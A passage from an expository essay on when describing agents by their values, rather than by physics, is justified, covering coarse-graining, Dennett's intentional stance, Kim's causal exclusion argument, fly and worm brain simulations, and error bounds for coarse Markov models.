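# Describing agents by their values rather than their physics: when the coarser description is justified

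## Physics, levels of description and values: the basic concepts

People explain and predict one another's behavior by what they want. When a woman walks into a café on a cold morning, a friend who knows that she likes tea expects her to order it. Physics could, in principle, predict the same order. A simulation that began with the state of every particle in and around her, and applied the laws those particles obey, would arrive at the sound waves of her order before she made them, or at the odds of each order if the laws leave something to chance. Such a simulation uses a microphysical, or fine-grained, description, which gives the state of every physical part of a system and the laws by which those parts change. That description does not include the word "want", which raises the question of what the word describes.

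The computer scientist John McCarthy described the same puzzle for software in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). A programmer with the complete listing of a program can find out everything it will do by simulating it and its environment, without using the concept of belief. McCarthy still saw good reasons to ascribe beliefs and goals to the program, all of which came from limits on what an observer can find out, compute or generalise. One of those limits is the number of physical variables to track, which is large for a computer and much larger for a person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that people seldom predict a computer from its physics, because the critical variables would overwhelm any calculator.

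One answer to the puzzle is that "want" belongs to a coarser description of the same system, and that a coarser description can be justified by the approximate predictions it supports. This answer depends largely on the optimality assumption, which is that the action a person takes serves her values, at least roughly, better than most of the actions she could have taken. Nearly every term in this assumption needs a definition.

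### Fine-grained states, coarse-graining and supervenience

Temperature is the standard example of a coarse quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) explains that giving the exact state of a gas takes three numbers for the position of each molecule and three for its momentum. A sealed litre jar of helium at room temperature and ordinary pressure holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² atoms, so its exact state is a list of about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. Its temperature is a single number. For a gas as simple as helium, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms, so anyone with the whole list could calculate the temperature, but nobody could recover the list from the temperature.

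Coarse-graining is a rule that maps many fine-grained states to one coarser state and drops the differences between them. Swapping the positions and momenta of two atoms in a helium gas changes the fine-grained state but not the temperature. Temperature is a macro-variable, which means that the fine-grained state determines its value, but a vast number of fine-grained states share that value. Each fine-grained state *x* has exactly one coarse state *M*(*x*), so grouping the states by their value of *M* divides the whole space of states into regions that don't overlap.

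The rule for which details to ignore is a choice, and physicists have trouble justifying theirs too. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann defined the equilibrium of a gas by dividing the possible positions and momenta of a single particle into a grid and counting how many particles fall in each cell, without regard to which particle is where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his procedure works only if the grid runs parallel to the position and momentum axes, that the grid can't be removed by shrinking its cells towards zero, and that no available justification is entirely satisfactory. The objection that describing a woman by her values depends on a human decision about which details to ignore therefore also applies to respected work in physics.

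Philosophers call the dependence of coarse facts on fine ones *supervenience*. Properties of one sort supervene on properties of another when two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because no one can alter those without altering some molecules. Temperature supervenes on the state of the atoms in the same way. The dependence need not run in both directions, since the atoms can change state while the temperature stays the same.

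Donald Davidson brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he suggested that nothing can change in some mental respect without changing in some physical respect. Almost everyone now accepts some version of this, including people who think that mind and matter are distinct. They disagree about whether a mental difference without a physical one would only break the laws of nature or would be impossible in any world. The weaker reading, that it would break the laws of nature, is enough for predicting everyday behaviour such as what people order in cafés.

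Supervenience is a weak condition, though. Any quantity that a physicist could compute from the full list of positions and momenta supervenes on that list, including many that nobody would ever use, such as the number of atoms in the left third of the jar whose speed in metres per second rounds to a prime number. If a woman's wants supervene on physical facts, they are compatible with physics, but it remains open whether they are more like temperature or more like the useless count of prime-speed atoms.

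It also remains open which physical facts wants depend on. The forged painting shares its colours with the original but not its author or auction price, which depend on things outside the canvas. Wants may likewise depend partly on things outside the body. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, holds that what an animal wants depends on how it did, will and would move in various environments, and on what resulted or would result from those movements. He means this as a claim about the wants themselves as well as the evidence for them. If he is right, a simulation of the woman's body without the café would probably omit something relevant.

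### Policy, reward function, planner and possible action

An agent's values are what the agent wants, according to a given description. Researchers formally represent them as a reward function or utility function, and use a few related terms that people tend not to distinguish in ordinary speech.

A *policy* is a rule stating what a system does in each situation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) allows policies to be probabilistic, so that a policy gives the probability of each next action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The woman's policy might be to order tea on cold mornings, water on hot ones, and coffee when the tea has run out. A policy doesn't specify what the system wants, so someone who had served her for a year could write hers down without any opinion about why she follows it.

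A *reward function* gives each state and action a number for how much the agent is taken to want it. On a cold morning, tea might get 1, coffee 0.6 and water 0.1. The number reflects only how much the description counts something as wanted for itself. The reward function is often confused with the "value function" used in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward). *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) explains that a state has high value in this technical sense if the agent can expect to get from it to states with high reward. Standing at the front of the queue brings the woman no reward, but it has a high value because tea comes next.

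The *planner* is the mapping from a reward function to a policy, and it represents the agent's competence and biases. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and π the policy, then π = *p*(*R*). Different planners can turn the same reward function into different policies. With the rewards above, a perfect planner always picks the action with the best prospects, so the woman orders tea every cold morning. Orseau et al. use a planner that picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, she orders tea on about nine cold mornings out of ten. A third planner might look only at the top line of the board and order whatever is there.

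An experiment with small children shows why it is useful to separate an agent's reward function from its planner. In a task called "Less Is More", which Sotala takes from the work of Carlson and colleagues, a child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receives the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five, although they understand the rule. Economists often define a preference as a function from the situation to a choice, which is close to what a policy is, and on that definition the children prefer fewer treats. It is more natural to say that they want more treats but cannot stop themselves from pointing at the bigger pile. On this account, the reward function is sensible and the planner is responsible for the odd choice. Sotala presumes that the children were unhappy with the outcome, but he notes that the researchers did not report their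 reactions, and the pointing alone is consistent with both accounts.

A *possible action* is an alternative that the description counts as open to the agent, whatever physics determines. The definition sets physics aside because a deterministic agent would otherwise have only one possible action. List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, treat a system as a set of histories, each a path through its states. They call an event possible at a moment if at least one history with the same past leads to it, and necessary if every history with that past does. In a deterministic system each past has exactly one continuation, so whatever is possible at a moment is also necessary. If the woman is such a system, then in this sense she can order only tea, and when we claim that tea serves her better than most of her alternatives, there are no alternatives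 to compare it with.

The friend means something more ordinary, namely that coffee is on the board, the woman can pay for it, and she would get it if she asked. McCarthy thought that such statements get their meaning from an approximate theory, and that this meaning may seem to vanish if someone tries to restate them in terms of complete states of the world. He imagined two ski instructors arguing over why a pupil fell. One says the pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees, and the other blames his failure to put weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film, they agree that it was the knees. Neither has to imagine an entire alternative universe, because they share a theory of skiing in which they can vary the knees and the weight separately. Within that theory, the question may well have a definite answer.

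### One thermostat under two descriptions

The thermostat is the usual test case because it is about the simplest thing that anyone has seriously proposed to describe by its goals. Orseau and colleagues, who take the example from Dennett, describe it both by a mechanical rule, which is to start heating if the temperature is below the setting, and by a goal, which is to keep the temperature close to the setting. The rule is a policy, while the goal is a reward function that is higher the nearer the room is to the setting. To predict what the thermostat will do from the reward function, the reader must also assume a competent planner and know that heaters warm rooms. The two descriptions are about equally simple, and they lead to the same predictions while the equipment works.

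Most systems are easier to describe in one way than the other. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and does better to use Newton's laws from the start. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, is easier to describe by what it values. It plays at a high level even without searching ahead, when it only reacts to the board, as a thermostat reacts to the temperature of the air. But its mechanical description consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. The choice of description therefore does not seem to depend on whether anything resembling deliberation goes on inside the system.

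The thermostat's two descriptions give different predictions if an installer connects the switch to a cooling unit by mistake. On a cold day the thermostat closes the switch, the room gets colder, and the switch stays closed. Someone using the mechanical rule would have predicted this, but someone who relied on the goal and assumed that the thermostat could detect what its switch now did would not. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if the consequences of its actions changed. Under this definition, an installed thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt to a change in the heater. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would likely have built the device differently. The goal of a comfortable room fits this larger system better than it fits the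 thermostat alone.

Bennett would exclude the box on other grounds. His unity condition requires that talk of wants group together episodes that have no mechanical description in common, such as an animal getting food in many different ways in response to many different sensory inputs. A creature that waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical fails this condition because one stimulus and one response account for all the facts. Thermostats fail for the same reason. Bennett grants that this makes the justification for talking of wants a matter of degree, but adds that some things don't qualify at all. The thermostat can therefore illustrate what a goal-based description consists of, but it is little help in judging whether such descriptions are worth having.

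### Whether a description predicts, whether it is true, and whether it is the only one

People who argue over whether a thermostat "really" wants a warm room tend to conflate three questions: whether a description in terms of values predicts what the thermostat does, whether that description is true, and whether it is the only such description that fits.

Prediction is the easiest of these to check. If the friend predicts that the woman will order tea, we can see whether she does. A description's predictions can also be good without being perfect, which matters because value-based predictions of people are never exact.

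Whether such a description is true is harder to settle, partly because people disagree about what would have to be true. Bennett separates the claim that statements like "she wants tea" are true from the claim that desires are items somebody might hope to locate and count. The first can hold even if the second is false, in which case the noun "desire" is only a manner of speaking. Critics who search the fine-grained description for an object called a want and do not find it have at most refuted the second claim. McCarthy similarly separates truth from prediction. He considers it *legitimate* to ascribe a want to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. By those standards, an ascription can be legitimate for a thermostat but of little use to the person fixing it.

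A description of a system by its values is almost never unique. Some failures of uniqueness are harmless. If we double every number in the woman's reward function, a perfect planner still orders tea. Others are more serious. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) observes that anyone can read any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be read as having the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The paper also cites a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward function which gives zero to everything is consistent with whatever a system does, because all actions then tie for best.

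Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary". That is probably too strong. Their examples show that behaviour alone does not pick out one set of goals, but some of the goals they list predict behaviour much better than others. The zero function rules out no behaviour, so nobody could use it to predict the woman's order. It also fails the optimality assumption, because an action that only ties with the alternatives is not better than most of them. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as one way of choosing a reference frame, and anyone who uses it has a reason for their choice.

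A description of an agent's beliefs or values can be true even if it isn't the only one that fits. Bennett and Dennett agree that if no evidence could settle which of two things an animal believes, there is no hidden fact about which it believes. The animal's state of mind is indeterminate on that point but may be definite on others. The friend can be right that the woman wants tea, even if nothing about her settles whether she wants the taste or the warmth.

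Someone deciding whether to describe a physical system by its values must first say what the description would add to a complete simulation, choose coarse variables whose present state predicts their future state, and define what counts as a possible action and what counts as an optimising one. They then compare the goal-based description with a mechanical one. If the goal-based description is better, they must separate what the agent wants from how well it pursues it, and look inside the system for evidence that behaviour does not supply. They can then test their predictions and identify where the description fails.

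## Asking what values add to a complete physical simulation

Suppose someone has a perfect simulation of the woman in the café, and it runs fast enough to be useful. Dennett's best-known argument is that this person would still be missing something without a description of her values, so the description is more than a substitute for the simulation. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that, whatever a desire is, it cannot be a cause of what she does in addition to the physical causes.

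### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting a system. Taking the *physical stance* means finding out what the system is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics. The café simulation is an extreme case, but a cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner is also taking this stance. Taking the *design stance* means ignoring the materials and assuming that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions fail if the clock is broken, and predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics.

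The *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs and desires the agent ought to have, given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires in light of those beliefs. By default, Dennett assumes that the agent believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. He also assumes that a person wants survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few other familiar things. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality, and revises this downward when the agent proves forgetful or confused.

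These defaults let the friend predict the tea from very little evidence, but the prediction then relies mostly on the optimality assumption. Dennett's chess example shows how much that assumption can narrow a prediction. A player usually has a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone taking the intentional stance often can't tell which of the six the player will choose, but can rule out all the others. Similarly, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases from her goals, although one might be very confident that she won't buy utilities today. Such predictions leave out detail about the outcome as well as about the starting conditions.

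### What the Martians miss

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett with a story about Martians who are to us as clever engineers are to thermostats. They track every particle on Wall Street and can predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. They do this without the intentional stance, never treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. If they don't need it, perhaps we only seem to be believers to observers as limited as ourselves.

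Dennett grants the Martians these abilities but replies that they would still miss something objective. He has them watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had dialled with a different finger or used other words, or if a different broker had made the call.

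The Martians predict every event, but they miss the fact that a huge number of physically different episodes would have had the same later effects as the one that occurred. A Martian who has computed only the actual trajectory doesn't know which other trajectories would have led to those effects. Dennett extends the point from orders to minds. He thinks that at some points in social life, what people do depends on whether they believe or desire a particular thing, and not on any of the countless other ways in which they differ.

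The Martians could close this gap because they know the laws. They could rerun the simulation with a thousand different finger movements and see that the effect on the market is the same. If wants supervene on physical facts, someone who can compute every alternative can find any pattern in what people want. However, the Martians would have to decide which alterations to try and then sort the runs by their results. A Martian who had sorted all the movements, voices and brokers into those that amount to an order and those that don't would have the concept of an order, whatever they called it. Dennett's example therefore shows that someone can predict everything that happens without knowing which details mattered, but not that physics leaves out any information.

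The example is also a limited illustration of values, because an order for shares is a move within the rules of an exchange, and the broker may have no personal desire for the shares. Dennett's second story deals with desires more directly. A Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will follow a telephone call. Mrs. Gardner answers, confirms that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating a vast number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away, and it finds the Earthling's success without these calculations inexplicable.

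A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could have included the Earthling in the simulation and would then have foreseen the prediction word for word. Dennett agreed but answered that the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the events had produced a true sentence about them.

That reply seems right, but it proves less than Dennett needs. If the Earthling dropped a marble into a mixing bowl and predicted that it would end up at the bottom, a Martian who could only reason forwards from the positions of particles would find this just as magical, yet nobody thinks the marble wants anything. The contest shows that coarse regularities are useful in general. To justify describing Mr. Gardner by his values, we need some way in which he differs from the marble. One candidate is the variety of means he would use. If the road is closed he takes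 another, if the shop is shut he finds a second one, and if the car won't start he may call a taxi, whereas the marble only rolls. This is close to Bennett's unity condition, which the drive home meets much better than the marble's roll does.

### Whether being an agent depends on who is looking

Nozick's objection gets some of its force from how Dennett treats an easier case. We could describe the lectern in Dennett's lecture room as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. For people, animals and some computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

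But what counts as "practical" depends on who is predicting. An engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning its goals, while her neighbour may find the goals helpful, and it would be odd if the thermostat were an agent for one and not the other. The Martian can likewise understand us without mentioning our goals. Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective".

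*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post for AI safety researchers, reads him as also conceding that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models it from a given observer's point of view. The post recommends that people stop debating whether future AI systems will be agents and ask how much sense it makes to consider them agents, given the available information.

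The two readings differ less than they seem to. How well a strategy predicts depends on the predictor's evidence and how much calculation they can do, but once these are fixed, the success rate is a matter of fact. A street map is still accurate even if someone who knows the town by heart has no use for it. Similarly, the Martian may not need to consider Mrs. Gardner's desires, even though predictions based on them would come true.

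This defence creates a problem that Dennett does not fully acknowledge. He excluded the lectern because nobody needs to attribute desires to it to predict what it does. The Martian does not need to attribute desires to us either, but Dennett included us by appealing to the pattern in our behaviour instead of to need. If need is irrelevant, the lectern qualifies too, because a desire to stay put predicts its behaviour perfectly. A defender has to exclude it on other grounds, such as that "it stays where it is" predicts equally well and is shorter. Dennett's later test for real patterns, that they allow a more compact description than a plain list of the data, partly supplies such grounds. The reply in *True Believers* succeeds against the charge that agency depends on the observer, but does not fully establish which systems qualify.

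### Kim's causal exclusion argument

Prediction is not the only thing people want from a description of someone's values. They also say that the woman ordered tea *because* she wanted it. Kim developed his objection to this over many years, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Applied to the café, it runs as follows:

1. The woman's desire for tea supervenes on her physical state. Call that state *P*.
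2. The desire is not identical to *P*, because many other physical states would have amounted to the same desire.
3. Physics is complete, in that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. *P*, together with her surroundings, is therefore enough to produce the movements of her mouth as she orders.
4. If an event has one sufficient cause, nothing else causes it at the same time, unless there are two independent causes each sufficient alone, as when two gunmen hit the same victim at the same instant.
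5. A desire and the brain state on which it supervenes are not like two gunmen.
6. The desire therefore does not cause her to order tea.

(If physics leaves something to chance, *P* fixes the odds of the movements instead, and the argument is otherwise much the same.)

Kim argued against the popular position that desires have a physical basis, are distinct from any physical state, and are causes in their own right. He still thought that desires have effects, but he preferred to reject the claim that they are distinct, by identifying each instance of a desire with the physical state that plays its role.

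Even if Kim were right, the friend could still predict the woman's order from her values, just as people can predict a storm from a falling barometer that doesn't cause it. But holding up the barometer's needle wouldn't prevent the storm, and if desires were like barometer readings, persuading the woman to want coffee wouldn't change her order. Predictions from her values would hold only while whatever connects those values to her choices stayed in place.

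### Proportional causes and interventions

Most replies dispute the fourth step. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet patch. The patch's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's principle its being red should have had no effect. That seems backwards, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo proposed that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include enough to bring the effect about without much irrelevant detail. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so it does not compete with redness as a second gunman would. On this view, *P* is likewise one way of wanting tea.

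James Woodward's interventionist theory, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), provides a test for such claims. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if someone could change *Y* by intervening on *X*. The intervention must set the value of *X* independently of *X*'s usual causes, affect *Y* only through *X*, and be uncorrelated with anything else that influences *Y*.

To intervene on the woman's desire for tea, the friend could toss a coin on each of sixty cold mornings before they set out for the café. On heads he gives her two cups of tea at home, to satisfy the desire, and on tails two cups of lukewarm water, to fill her up equally. Suppose the coin lands heads thirty times, and she orders tea at the café on 3 of the 30 mornings after drinking tea at home and on 27 of the 30 mornings after drinking water. The intervention lowered the frequency of tea orders from 90% to 10%. The coin toss ensures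 that neither the weather nor her mood determined which drink she got at home. A sceptic could still suspect that the caffeine changed her order in some way that didn't involve her desire for tea, in which case the friend should repeat the experiment with decaffeinated tea.

Her brain was in a different microphysical state on each of the thirty mornings after water, and she ordered tea on 27 of them. Replacing *P* with another state that also amounts to wanting tea usually makes no difference. Christian List and Peter Menzies build on this point in their reply to Kim, *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). They count something as the cause if the effect would occur with it and would not occur without it. If the woman had not wanted tea, she would not have ordered it. If she had not been in exactly state *P*, she would probably have been in a very similar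 state and ordered tea anyway. By this standard the desire is the cause and *P* is not, so the mental cause excludes the physical one, the reverse of what Kim argued.

The result depends on how we describe the effect. The exact sound wave of her order would have been different if *P* had been slightly different, so the desire is too coarse to explain the sound wave. Similarly, the stockbroker's fine-grained state explains his finger movements, while his intention explains the order.

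Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that nobody can intervene on a desire in Woodward's sense. Changing the desire means changing the physical state on which it supervenes, and that state is itself a cause of the order, so the intervention always affects the order by a second route. Woodward replied that the condition about routes was meant for separate causes, such as the caffeine. Supervenience by definition makes it impossible to change a desire while its physical basis stays the same, so an experiment is not flawed for failing to do so. His answer is persuasive, partly because Baumgartner's standard would rule out too much. It would imply that temperature can never cause a jar of helium to burst, because nobody can heat the helium without changing the motion of its atoms.

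Two difficulties remain. The first is that Kim thought of causation as one thing producing another, while experiments with coins and teacups only establish that one thing depends on another. Someone who shares his conception can accept every result above and still say that *P* does all the producing, although dependence is enough for anyone who wants to predict or influence the woman. The second, which Laura Franklin-Hall has raised against interventionists, is the choice of alternatives. *P* makes no difference compared with a similar state in which the woman still wants tea, but it makes a large difference compared with a state in which she is asleep. The advantage of the desire over *P* therefore depends on a judgement about which alternatives are relevant, as does any claim that tea was the best of her possible actions. Work on causal abstraction has since supplied formal conditions for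 a coarse causal model to agree with a finer one, but those conditions apply only once the variables have been chosen.

### How well anyone predicts behaviour from the nervous system

Nobody has anything like the Martians' simulation. The closest attempts simulate the nervous systems of small animals. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a *simulation* if it matches a system's outputs, and an *emulation* if it does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

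The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to simulate completely. It is about a millimetre long, has around 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can produce basic crawling, but signals currently pass only from its simulated neurons to the body. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals also pass from the body back to the neurons. It includes 136 of the neurons, and its simulated body follows a chemical signal in a zigzag, as a real worm does. This is only one of the worm's behaviours, which also include learning, sleeping and searching for mates.

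Separately, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biophysics. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the networks accurately predicted neural activity for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each, or at most about 20 seconds. Extending this to 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms if current trends hold. The networks predict only neural activity and don't model what the worm senses or does.

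The best results so far come from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled about 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines the strength of their connection, and the researchers could adjust only one number in the model. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the response evidently depended on the real wiring.

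For a less selective test, they used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis, then activated each type with light in living flies. Of the 11 types predicted to cause extension, 10 did, as did 4 of the 95 predicted to do nothing. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always guessing "no" would have been right about 92, or 87%, so it is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 types that work, with one false alarm. Across a broader set of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, Zanichelli and colleagues report 91% accuracy.

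This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it is narrower than press reports suggested. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* said the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the proboscis test, which covered a single movement in response to artificial stimulation. Shiu and colleagues also explain some of the model's wrong predictions. Its neurons don't fire until stimulated, so activating a neuron that inhibits others has no effect by itself. Another cell type seems to act through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits.

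This omission matters when comparing the simulation with a description based on values. Real flies extend their proboscis to sugar when they are hungry, and hunger acts on the brain largely through chemical signals of this sort. The simulation therefore leaves out much of the machinery behind the state we would most naturally describe as wanting food. So far, the two descriptions have mostly been useful for different questions. A student who knows only that flies like sugar, dislike bitter things and eat when hungry could predict a good deal about when the proboscis will extend, but not which of the 106 cell types would trigger it.

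The startup Eon Systems later made a more ambitious claim, that it had connected an emulation of the fly's brain to a virtual body and obtained several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published code covered the brain model from the 2024 paper, but the novel part, the link to the body, was still unreleased. In September 2026, after the release of a new connectome that included the fly's nerve cord, many videos of virtual flies playing computer games appeared online. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said that it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others. Other projects trained a very flexible controller on top of the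 connectome, and that controller could account for most of the behaviour. Mineault considers getting the full loop to work in an intact connectome still a research problem.

Mineault also lists what a connectome leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. For larger animals there isn't even a connectome. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail for a connectome is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

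None of these models is microphysical, either. The fly model represents each neuron, which contains an enormous number of atoms, with a voltage and a few other quantities, and it gives every neuron the same threshold and time constants. Shiu and colleagues discarded nearly everything about the fly's physical state and then checked whether the simplified model could predict what the fly would do. In practice, the alternative to describing an animal by its values is another coarse description, which has to be justified by the same kind of test.

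## Choosing coarse variables that predict their own future

Whether a coarse description predicts anything depends on which variables it keeps. If Shiu and colleagues had described the fly's brain by the temperature of each layer instead of the voltage of each neuron, their model would also have been coarse, but little help in predicting the proboscis's movement. The usual standard for choosing coarse variables is closure. Macro-variables are closed if their present values predict their future values and knowing the finer details wouldn't improve the prediction.

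### Closure in a system with four states

Let *x* be the fine-grained state of a system, *T* the law that carries it forward one step, and *M* the coarse-graining. The macro-variable is closed if there is a coarse law *C* such that, for every *x*,

*M*(*T*(*x*)) = *C*(*M*(*x*)).

We get the left side by running the system for one step and then coarse-graining the result. We get the right side by coarse-graining first and then applying the coarse law *C*. If the two sides are always equal, someone who knows only *M*(*x*) can predict the next value of *M* as well as someone who knows *x*, and can predict the value after that by applying *C* again.

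A coarse description can be closed even when outside events affect the system. The weather affects what the woman in the café drinks, and List and Pivato suggest representing such influences as extra randomness in the system's laws. When the laws involve chance, predicting with the detailed laws and then coarsening the result must give the same probabilities as coarsening first and then predicting with the coarse laws.

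To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the woman's brain is in one of four states each morning. In A1 and A2 she prefers tea, and in B1 and B2 she prefers coffee. The probabilities of her next state depend only on her present one, so this is a Markov chain. Overnight, she moves from either tea state to a coffee state with probability 0.20, and from either coffee state to a tea state with probability 0.10.

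The grouping into A and B is exactly closed. A1 and A2 may differ in other ways, for instance if she usually moves from A1 to B1 and from A2 to B2 when she switches to coffee, but this doesn't affect the chance that she will prefer coffee tomorrow. The friend can therefore use a model with two states instead of four. If she prefers tea today, the probability that she will prefer it tomorrow is 0.80, and the probability for the day after is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.66.

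Now suppose that A1 leads to coffee with probability 0.15 and A2 with probability 0.25. No coarse law is exactly right any more, because the probability of coffee depends on which tea state she is in, which the coarse description leaves out. A coarse model that keeps using 0.20 is wrong by 0.05 if she is certainly in A1 or certainly in A2. It is wrong by less if she could be in either, and it is exactly right for the next day if both are equally likely.

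### How the error grows over several steps

The friend may want to predict more than one day ahead. The model underestimates her taste for tea most if she starts in A1, never crosses into A2, and always returns from coffee to A1. Her true probability of switching to coffee is then 0.15 every night, and the probabilities that she prefers tea are as follows.

| Nights ahead | Coarse model | True value | Error | 0.05 per night, added up |
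|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Long run | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.07 | No useful limit |

Each night adds at most 0.05 of new error, so the total after *k* nights can't exceed 0.05 × *k*. That limit is far too high here, because only 70% of the existing error remains after each night (1 − 0.20 − 0.10, using the coarse model's two switching probabilities). The error peaks at just under 0.10 on the fifth night and then falls. If she rarely changed her preference, nearly all of the existing error would remain each night, and the total would keep growing for much longer.

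Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, prove a bound of the same form for Markov chains in general. The error after *k* steps is at most the initial error plus *k* times the largest single-step mismatch. They measure error over all the fine-grained states, which the coarse model has to estimate, so the bound can be large even when a grouping's coarse predictions are perfect.

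How much error is acceptable depends on what the prediction is for. If the friend is ordering for her tomorrow, he would order tea whether its probability is 0.80 or 0.85. If he is ordering five days ahead, the coarse model gives tea a probability of 0.45 when the true probability is 0.54, so he would order coffee even though tea is more likely. Approximate predictions from macro-variables are therefore justified if fine-grained states with the same coarse value have nearly the same coarse futures, and if the remaining error over the period in question is too small to change the predictor's decision.

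The friend could also notice imperfect closure without knowing about the four states. *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* (2018) points out that when a grouping is only nearly exact, the coarse process may stop being a Markov chain, so its past can help predict its future. Suppose the woman is equally likely to start in A1 or A2 and never crosses between them. After ten nights without a change, she is probably in A1, because she would have been more likely to switch from A2, and her chance of switching on the next night has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.17. So a friend who remembers how long she has been drinking tea can predict her next choice better than one who knows only that she prefers it today.

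### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Some systems seem to offer no shortcut for predicting them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if finding its state after a million steps requires running it for a million steps or doing an equivalent amount of work. If people are like this at the level of physics, the quick prediction by the woman's friend may seem unjustified.

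In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether complex systems can still have predictable coarse descriptions. They mostly used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns black or white to each of the eight possible colour combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

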